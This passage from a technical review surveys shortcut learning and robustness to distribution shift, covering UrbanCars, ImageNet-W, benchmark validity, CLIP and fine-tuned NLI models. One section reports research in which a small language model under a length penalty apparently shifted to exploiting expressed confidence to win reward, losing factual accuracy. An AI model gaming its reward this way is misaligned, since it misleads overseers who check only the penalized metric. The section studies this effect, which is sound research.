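Ye and colleagues left open whether any method could do well under both kinds of shift. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to build one in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*. Their method, W2D, trains mainly on the examples with the largest errors, much as GroupDRO focuses on the sources with the largest errors. It also mutes the features the network relies on most, as RSC does. W2D scored +3 for diversity shift and +1 for correlation shift, and was the only method to score above plain training on both.

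The gains under diversity shift are modest but fairly consistent. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.4% on PACS and from 42.6% to 44.5% on Terra Incognita. Under correlation shift, the positive score again comes only from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 29.9% to 31.0%. W2D was half a point better than plain training on CelebA and slightly worse on NICO, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no statistically significant advantage on either. Combining two specialized methods avoided RSC's losses on CelebA but did not produce a clear gain under both kinds of shift.

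A method's success may not even extend to a stronger or weaker version of the same shift. *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think* reports that the robustness of neural networks can be inconsistent across degrees of a shift. Most benchmarks fix the degree of shift for each data set, so their rankings of methods may hold only near that degree.

Some recent work still covers only one of the two kinds of shift. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed connected regions from 40 tabular data sets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing regions, which is a diversity shift. A model that adds up smooth curves, one for each column or pair of columns, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. Smooth curves are a sensible way to fill a gap in the data, but they offer no obvious protection when a misleading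 column stops predicting the answer, which the study did not test.

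## Removing one shortcut and relying on another

None of the specialized methods in the last section reliably helped under two kinds of shift. When the training data contain two shortcuts, a method that removes one can even make a model much less accurate on data where the other fails. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named this effect after the arcade game in which a player knocks down one mole and another pops up.

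### Two shortcuts in one picture

Each picture in the UrbanCars data set shows a car and another object in front of a background. A network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, equally often. Within each type of car, the background and object vary independently, so 4.75% of the training pictures have only an unusual background, another 4.75% have only an unusual object, and 0.25% have both.

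Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy in each of these three cases. The table converts these drops into accuracies, in per cent. JTT trains a network briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the pictures the first network got wrong. GroupDRO (the reweighting method from the last section) and SUBG both need labels that give the type of background or object in each training picture. SUBG discards pictures until all groups are the same size.

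| Training method | In distribution | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for one epoch | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| JTT, first network trained for two epochs | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
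| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble (their own method) | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

With background labels, GroupDRO raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by about 9 points but lowered it on unusual objects by about 17. With object labels, the pattern reversed. SUBG with object labels was right on only a third of the pictures with unusual backgrounds, which is worse than guessing.

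JTT showed the same reversal when only the length of the first network's training changed. After one epoch (one pass through the data), an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The early mistakes therefore come mostly from pictures with unusual backgrounds, and giving those pictures extra weight makes the final network rely less on the background. After the second epoch, more of the mistakes come from pictures with unusual objects.

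Li and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two single-cue tests, but it can be calculated from their figures. Across ordinary training and the 12 variants that use no shortcut labels, excluding their own method, accuracy on unusual backgrounds correlates with accuracy on unusual objects at −0.49 (95% interval −0.82 to 0.08). With so few methods, this is weak evidence of a general trade-off, but it doesn't support the idea that methods robust to one cue tend to be robust to the other.

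### Watermarks in ImageNet

ImageNet has a similar shortcut that nobody added deliberately. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but no validation pictures of cartons do. Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation picture. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, although its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

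They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with methods meant to reduce its reliance on watermarks, textures or backgrounds. Repainting the training pictures in artistic styles reduced the accuracy lost to altered textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But the loss from changed backgrounds grew from 5.2 to 5.7 points, and the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of only three pictures because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. Training on watermarked pictures lowered the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points and increased the loss from changed backgrounds by only 0.15 points. These side effects are far smaller than those on UrbanCars.

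A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures showed a larger reversal. With only its last layer retrained, it lost 19.8 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary vision transformer. But it lost more than the ordinary one when backgrounds changed, 10.4 points compared with 5.4. This extra loss disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

### How the other shortcut takes over

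Suppose a network can classify an UrbanCars picture by the car's shape, the background or the object. Shape always indicates the correct class but is slow to learn, while the background and the object are quick to learn and each indicate the correct class 95% of the time.

In ordinary training, the network soon learns to use the background and the object, which together give a confident, correct answer for about 90% of the pictures. These pictures then add little to the training error, so learning shape would reduce it only slightly. If a penalty stops the network from using the background, its answers become less certain and the training error rises. Learning shape could reduce this error, but relying more on the object is quicker and works for 95% of the pictures. Learning shape would then help only with the remaining 5%, and a large network may memorize those instead.

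Accuracy can also fall without any increase in reliance on the object. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once, calls the effects of their interaction unknown. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked them out for a simple linear model. In one version, the features are independent once the label is given, and logistic regression has unlimited training data. Each feature then casts a vote of size

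log[q/(1 − q)],

where q is the share of training examples in which the feature points to the right label. The classifier adds up the votes and is right if the total for the correct label is positive.

In an invented example, shape as the classifier perceives it is right 90% of the time, and the background and object are each right 95% of the time. Their votes are 2.2, 2.9 and 2.9.

| Test picture | Total with all three votes | Total without the background vote |
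|---|---|---|
| Unusual background | 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 + 2.9 = 5.1 |
| Unusual object | 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |
| Both unusual | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.6 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |

The object's vote stays at 2.9 throughout, but the classifier starts to fail on unusual objects because the background no longer cancels that misleading vote. Alavi proved that removing a shortcut causes such a failure exactly when the total before removal was positive and no larger than the vote removed. Removal always improves the worst total over all combinations, here from −3.6 to −0.7. The UrbanCars results fit this prediction, since all four methods that used labels for only one shortcut raised accuracy when both cues were unusual. We can't tell from the accuracies alone whether those networks also relied more on the remaining cue.

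Alavi tested the prediction on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, with a watermark as another shortcut. Randomly swapping backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomly adding and removing watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with swapped backgrounds and to 85.8% with varied watermarks. It reached 98.2% when training varied both.

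In another experiment, a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, such as coloured borders. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on pictures where only the other four pointed to the wrong animal. The experiment also showed that stress tests can miss shortcuts when they change one cue at a time. With all eight shortcuts available, changing one rarely altered the network's answer, because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts. The ordinary UrbanCars network shows the same problem on a smaller scale, with more than 80% accuracy when only one cue is unusual but 28% when both are.

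### When removing a shortcut does no harm

In Alavi's model, removing the background is harmless if the true feature's vote exceeds the remaining shortcut's. If shape were right 97% of the time, its vote would be 3.5, which is larger than the object's. The removal also has to be thorough to cause much damage. In simulations where only half the training examples had randomized shortcuts, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

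Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, varied the difficulty of the true feature in text and number tasks. They planted two shortcuts in each training set, a telltale word or number and a match between the two inputs, and trained BERT to avoid only the telltale cue. Their methods included reweighting, which gives less weight to examples that the cue already solves, and confidence regularization, which trains the model to be less certain about those examples. They then measured how often BERT's answers agreed with the match when the match carried no information, so 50% agreement means no reliance on it.

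| Task | Ordinary accuracy without shortcuts | Agreement with the match, ordinary training | Reweighting | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 94.5 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Compare two sums | 83.0 | 60.6 | 90.4 | 56.3 |
| Check divisibility of sums | 49.9 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 67.6 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| "And" and "or" statements | 100.0 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 62.7 |
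| Commonsense pronouns | 50.2 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

With reweighting, BERT switched almost completely to the match on the two tasks it could not otherwise do, and hardly at all on the easiest number task. The "and" and "or" task is a partial exception, because BERT solved it perfectly without shortcuts, yet reweighting still made it follow the match much more often. Being able to learn the true feature therefore does not always prevent a switch to another shortcut.

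Ravichander and colleagues write that the model's reliance on the match "consistently" increased, but it fell on three of the six tasks with confidence regularization. On the pronoun task, confidence regularization had also left much of the model's reliance on the telltale cue in place.

Labelling both shortcuts prevents the switch but can lower accuracy. On UrbanCars, SUBG with both labels shrinks every group to the size of the rarest, which leaves about 1% of the training pictures. Its accuracy on unusual backgrounds and on unusual objects was about 16 points below that of ordinary training. Another method, DI, did better, with 87% to 89% accuracy on all three tests, though its in-distribution accuracy fell from 97.6% to 89.0%. The choice of groups also matters. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* found that some groupings gave worse results than no mitigation.

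### One last layer for each shortcut

To use Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, researchers need to know which shortcuts exist but not which pictures contain them. The method alters the training pictures in a different way for each shortcut, such as swapping backgrounds or adding watermarks. All the pictures pass through the same network, but each kind of alteration has its own last layer. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test picture most resembles and gives more weight to the matching layer.

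On UrbanCars, the method kept accuracy above 90% on all three tests. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell by 6.2 points with watermarks, 61.0 with altered textures and 3.8 with changed backgrounds. All three drops were smaller than those with ordinary training.

Covering every shortcut may matter more than having separate layers. A single last layer that Li and colleagues trained on all the ImageNet alterations also did better than ordinary training on every shortcut measure, although the full method beat it on most of them. In Alavi's UrbanCars experiments, a single network trained with both cues randomly swapped reached 94.1% accuracy on its worst group. These remedies depend on someone knowing the shortcuts, because no one can tell from the training data alone which feature will later stop predicting the label.

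### Penalizing long answers

Something similar can happen when developers correct one flaw in a language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to write answers that another model scores highly. Because long answers often score higher, they subtracted a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty had neither side effect.

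Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting confidence once longer answers no longer increased its reward. The penalty may instead have discouraged expressions of doubt directly, because they add words. Either way, anyone checking only answer length would have judged the training a success. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out a similar substitution.

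### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

If removing one shortcut can expose another, methods may rank differently on benchmarks that contain different shortcuts. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares published results for 22 methods by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of images, such as land birds on water. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA and negatively with those on NICO++, a dataset of objects, plants and animals in settings such as autumn, dim light and water. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

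They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks on which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, then calculate

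K = log[P(worst-group labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary network)].

A high K means discouraging the shortcut makes correct answers in the worst group much more likely. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The shortcut therefore seems to cause little of the difficulty on NICO++, which may explain why results there differ from those on Waterbirds.

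A benchmark built from ImageNet pictures with different backgrounds failed all three criteria. MNLI, where the shortcut was words such as "not", failed the third. Waterbirds and Citybirds did best on the third criterion, but Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so close agreement between the two benchmarks is unsurprising.

When the researchers ran the methods themselves on 11 benchmarks, eight different methods came first on at least one, but some leads were tiny. On Colored MNIST, the winner scored 71.1%, and two simpler methods scored 71.0% and 70.8%. Four methods that mainly reweight or resample the data, including GroupDRO, did well fairly consistently.

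Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for a new data set and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this approach on eight data sets, and it beat GroupDRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, on six of them. But it beat simple resampling, the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks, on only five. Its average was also half a point lower than resampling's, mainly because it scored almost 8 points lower on one data set.

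The benchmark study *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also found that the benefit of these methods depends on how strong the shortcut is. On altered handwritten digits, they gave no substantial gain when up to 85% of the training examples with the shortcut had the label associated with it. At 95%, most methods improved a standard measure of ranking accuracy by about 5 to 10%. The gains on chest X-rays were less regular.

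## Models pretrained on very large data collections

The remedies in the last section change how a network learns from a given set of images, and most of them work only against shortcuts that someone has already identified. Training on hundreds of millions of web images doesn't require identifying the shortcuts first, and it has produced the strongest evidence that robustness can generalize across distribution shifts.

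OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. In training, the networks learn to produce similar lists for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for an image and another image's caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

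### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that was trained on ImageNet and had the same ImageNet accuracy. It then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labelled images. The last column of the table shows how this changed CLIP's accuracy. Accuracies are percentages, and the other figures are percentage points.

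| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference | Change after training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 | −1.9 |

CLIP did better on all five shifted sets, and since the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy can't explain the difference. The gain on ImageNet-A is exaggerated, because that set contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is likely to fail on many of them too. But the gains on renditions, sketches and household objects are also far larger than those from the training methods in earlier sections. Copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data probably don't explain the gains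 either, because OpenAI searched for duplicates of pictures from 35 test collections and found that they rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

Training CLIP on ImageNet's labels then raised its accuracy on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection procedure, and lowered it on the other four sets. Most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, because its ImageNet accuracy had risen from 76% to 85%, and ordinary models with the higher accuracy also do better under shift. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports slightly better results for models from OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP. Fine-tuning made them less robust, but they kept a significant part of their advantage.

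Extra data helped much less among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested before CLIP existed. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Google's EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million pictures, had 1.1, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same pictures had −0.2. The gains also varied between shifts. On neighbouring video frames, EfficientNet-L2's effective robustness was 2.4 points for one video collection and 7.4 for the other.

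One possible reason for the smaller gains is that developers usually released such networks only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. Fine-tuning made CLIP less robust, and it may have had the same effect on these networks.

### The advantage is smaller on edited images

The five shifts in the table are all natural. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) checked whether models like CLIP are equally good on edited images. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, they measured what percentage of its ImageNet accuracy each model keeps on natural shifts and on artificial ones such as ImageNet-C. The table shows six of the models they tested, including two pairs with similar ImageNet accuracy.

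| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Kept on natural shifts | Kept on artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 75.5 | 93.8 | 67.6 |
| ResNet-34, trained on ImageNet | 73.3 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50, 12 million captioned pictures | 36.0 | 71.5 | 29.9 |
| ResNet trained on part of ImageNet | 36.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 44.3 | 38.8 | 64.7 |

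The second pair gives the cleaner comparison because its networks are closer in size. Training on captioned pictures raised the share of accuracy kept by 44 points on natural shifts but only 4 on artificial ones. CLIP keeps more than EfficientNet-L2 on natural shifts and less on artificial ones, so which looks more robust depends on the kind of shift tested.

A rough calculation from the published figures gives a correlation of 0.52 between the shares kept on natural and artificial shifts, based on the 16 models with both scores. The correlation falls to 0.28 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy, with a 95% interval from about −0.27 to 0.69. This interval is too wide to show whether the two kinds of robustness are unrelated or moderately related, but it makes a very strong link unlikely. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly found that CLIP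 generally improved on standard models only under natural shifts.

### Which part of CLIP's training made the difference

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text in classification, and the training objective of matching similar pairs.

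Earlier experiments had made the number of training images an unlikely cause of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet training images per class by up to a factor of 32, and in another experiment cut the number of classes to as few as 125. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not.

To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained CLIP on these images with their text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with ImageNet's labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on shifted test sets. When the new CLIP models started from the text network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions, they became more accurate, but no more robust than models on that line with the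 same ImageNet accuracy.

The researchers then tried the reverse, keeping the web pictures and removing most of the text. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP does show effective robustness when trained on this collection. They took a network trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier got 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. CLIP, trained on all the pictures and captions, got 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the classifier used no language model.

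The wording of the phrases that CLIP compares with pictures did not explain its robustness either. Some of the more than one hundred wordings tested raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much like the half-guessing model described earlier. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's, but without text, had little or no effective robustness.

That leaves the kind of pictures as the main cause. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to a "more diverse" training distribution. This is plausible but goes a little beyond their experiments, which compared only two sources of pictures, Flickr and ImageNet, and didn't measure diversity. Some other difference between the two sources could be responsible.

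### No source is best for every shift

A test with six data sources makes diversity a less convincing explanation. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on pictures from Flickr (YFCC), Wikipedia, Reddit (RedCaps), the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two broader web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They compared the models' effective robustness, again using ImageNet as the ordinary test.

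| Shifted test | Most robust source |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | No clear difference |
| ImageNet-R | LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shutterstock |
| ObjectNet | RedCaps |

A developer choosing training data would pick Shutterstock after testing on sketches but RedCaps after testing on household objects. RedCaps consists mostly of photographs that people posted to Reddit, which may be why it helps with objects in ordinary homes, though the study did not test that explanation.

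For a given shift, models trained on a mix of 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION were more robust than models trained on the worse source alone and less robust than those trained on the better one. Training on all 30 million pictures gave almost the same line. Varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's.

They explain this with a version of the round-cloud model from earlier. Let θ be the direction that separates the two classes in the training data, θ₁ the direction in the ordinary test set, and θ₂ the direction in the shifted one. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes separate in each test set. If there are many dimensions and enough data, the models lie on a line through the origin on the probit scale, with

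slope = [cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁].

The amount of data and the training algorithm affect both accuracies equally, so they move a model along the line but not off it. The source of the data changes θ and therefore the slope.

A classifier trained on two sources learns a weighted average of their directions. The numerator and denominator of its slope are then weighted averages too, so its slope lies between those of the two sources. As an invented example, suppose ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal and the two sources' directions have the same length. If the first source's cosines are 0.80 for the ordinary test and 0.40 for the shifted test, its slope is 0.5. If the second source's cosines are 0.60 and 0.54, its slope is 0.9. An equal mixture has a slope of 0.47/0.70, or about 0.67. If the first source has the higher slope on another shift, the mixture's slope will still lie between the two.

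Adding data can still raise accuracy on every test, because a larger mixture can move the model further along its line. Most of the experiments used 15 million pictures or fewer, far below CLIP's 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues expect the results to hold at larger scale because small CLIP models follow the same trend as large ones.

Models trained on web pictures can, as a group, beat models trained on ImageNet on several natural shifts, but the best source of web pictures depends on the shift. The invented table of blurred and pixelated images near the beginning shows the same pattern, with one group ahead on every test while the order within it changes.

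### Which accuracy counts as ordinary

All these measurements of effective robustness treat accuracy on ImageNet as in-distribution accuracy. That is right for a ResNet trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP, for which ImageNet is out of distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse the result. Models trained on YFCC looked more robust on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when that test set was made from YFCC pictures.

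Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both:

β(x, y) = expit(wₓ logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b).

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet, y is accuracy on held-out pictures from the other training source, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The weights wₓ and w_y and the constant b are fitted by least squares. The baseline β(x, y) is a plane above two axes, one for each ordinary accuracy, rather than a line. Effective robustness is accuracy on the shifted test set minus β(x, y).

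In an invented example, an ImageNet model scores 60% on ImageNet, 40% on YFCC pictures and 50% on the shifted set, and a YFCC model scores 40%, 60% and 50%. With wₓ = w_y = 0.5 and b = 0, the plane predicts 50% for both, so neither has any effective robustness. For a weaker ImageNet model that scores 40% on ImageNet and 23% on YFCC pictures, the same plane predicts about 31% on the shifted set. Someone who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would compare this model with the YFCC model, because both score 40%, and would credit the YFCC model with 19 points of extra robustness.

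To label the real test sets, Shi and colleagues searched the text that came with the pictures for ImageNet class names and kept 50 pictures for each of 400 to 450 classes. They fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on up to 15 million LAION pictures, or on mixtures of the two, and did the same for YFCC. The table shows effective robustness for LAION models, in percentage points. The OpenCLIP models were trained on 400 million LAION pictures and were not used to fit the plane.

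| Shifted test | 14 LAION models, ImageNet only | 14 LAION models, both tests | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.3 |

The second predictor also made the fit much closer. R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98 for ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 for ImageNet-Sketch. The average effective robustness of YFCC models also fell, but by less, from 2.6 to 0.8 points.

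Some of this improvement was inevitable. Adding a predictor can never worsen a least-squares fit, and accuracy on LAION pictures also indicates which models trained on LAION, so the plane can account for much of any difference between the groups, whatever its cause. The OpenCLIP results are better evidence because the fit excluded those models. Almost all of their apparent advantage on sketches also disappeared, and their advantage on ImageNet-R shrank by four-fifths.

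The corrected figures change the explanation for CLIP's accuracy on sketches but not the accuracy itself, so a user with sketches to classify should still prefer it to a ResNet that gets most of them wrong. If the web pictures include many drawings, a test set made from them does too, and accuracy on that test set already reflects how well a model handles drawings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may be less of a shift for models trained on web data.

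When effective robustness is measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, the LAION models are above the line on all four shifts and the ImageNet models are below it. In a collection containing both, effective robustness on one shift will therefore tend to rise with effective robustness on another. Much of that correlation comes from the training data, a second common cause that controlling for ImageNet accuracy does not remove.

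Some methods kept an advantage even with both predictors, though not on every shift. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning. For models pretrained on LAION, its effective robustness was 7.4 points on ImageNet-R and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, but less than one point on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. These are the same two test sets that correlated most strongly across Jordan's thousand ResNet-18 copies. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of a model with averaged weights. Shi and colleagues' method also requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't apply it when that data is private.

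### From mild shifts to strong ones

*Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, the October 2023 study mentioned earlier, compared models under different degrees of the same shift. The researchers added random noise to handwritten digits in ten steps. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to help under shift. For each method, they selected the three networks that did best at step 4. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of these networks as the noise increased.

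| Method | Small network, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | ResNet-50, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup (blends training pictures) | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD (hides which source a picture came from) | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| SD (penalizes large outputs) | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
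| VREx (evens out error across sources) | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

With ResNet-50, ordinary training and SD are almost tied at step 4, but SD leads by 22 points at step 6. With the small network, CAD leads Mixup at step 4 but trails it by more than 10 points at step 6. Among individual networks, those that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise.

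The title's warning about brittleness is fair for accuracy, which can collapse after a small increase in noise, but less so for the ranking of methods. Across the nine methods with published figures, accuracy at step 4 correlates with accuracy at step 6 at 0.92 for the small network and 0.82 for ResNet-50. These estimates are imprecise with only nine methods, but a developer who chose a method by its step 4 results would probably have got one of the better ones at step 6. The choice would not have carried over to a different network, since VREx ranks third of the nine with the small network and last with ResNet-50.

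Robustness to a strong shift did not always extend to a mild one. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled mild noise well. But networks trained on clean and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained on clean digits alone. For small colour photographs altered to look poorly lit, training on the darkest, grainiest versions lowered accuracy under milder changes and even on unaltered pictures.

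CLIP showed similar problems when the researchers kept its image network fixed and trained only a last layer on clean digits. It matched a network trained from scratch on clean digits, but with the mildest noise the ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind. On rotated digits, the pretrained networks were slightly worse than networks trained from scratch for small and moderate rotations and much better for large ones.

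In another test, networks had to classify ImageNet pictures of 15 kinds of bird. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP to both noise and low resolution, and their lead grew as the shift got stronger. But they had an obvious advantage because the birds came from ImageNet. The test also used CLIP in a limited way, by training only a last layer on its fixed features. Further training on mildly noisy pictures sometimes made the pretrained networks much more robust.

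The researchers suggest that CLIP's training data contain very little noise of this kind. This explanation is consistent with the other experiments, in which data was important, but it is hard to reconcile with the LAION search described earlier, where noisy pictures were easy to find. Training on noisy photographs of everyday scenes may not help much with noisy handwritten digits.

### Specialised images

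More recent vision-language models also perform very differently on different kinds of data, as Jeon and colleagues found in tests on wildlife, satellite and tissue images. But those results are averages over several models, so they can't show whether the best model for everyday pictures is also the best for specialised ones.

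## Fine-tuned language models across text test sets

Boglioni and colleagues tested language models on several shifted test sets and asked whether models that do better on one also do better on another, after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. The task was natural language inference, which involves judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty", and does neither for "The man is famous". They dropped pairs like the last one because different test sets label them by different rules. The model therefore only has to choose between implication and contradiction, and guessing gets 50%.

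### The experiment

They used two families of models, OPT from 2022 in four sizes (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 from 2024 in three (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 sentence pairs from either MNLI or SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs based on image captions. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the rest fixed. They then tested each model on MNLI or SNLI, whichever it had not trained on, and on six other collections.

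The table shows accuracy in per cent for the largest model of each family after training on 128 pairs. Each figure is an average over three runs, taken at the point in training where in-distribution accuracy was highest.

| Test set | Content | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ten genres of English | 89.0 (in distribution) | 87.4 (in distribution) | 86.0 | 84.1 |
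| SNLI | Image captions | 86.8 | 81.8 | 96.1 (in distribution) | 98.0 (in distribution) |
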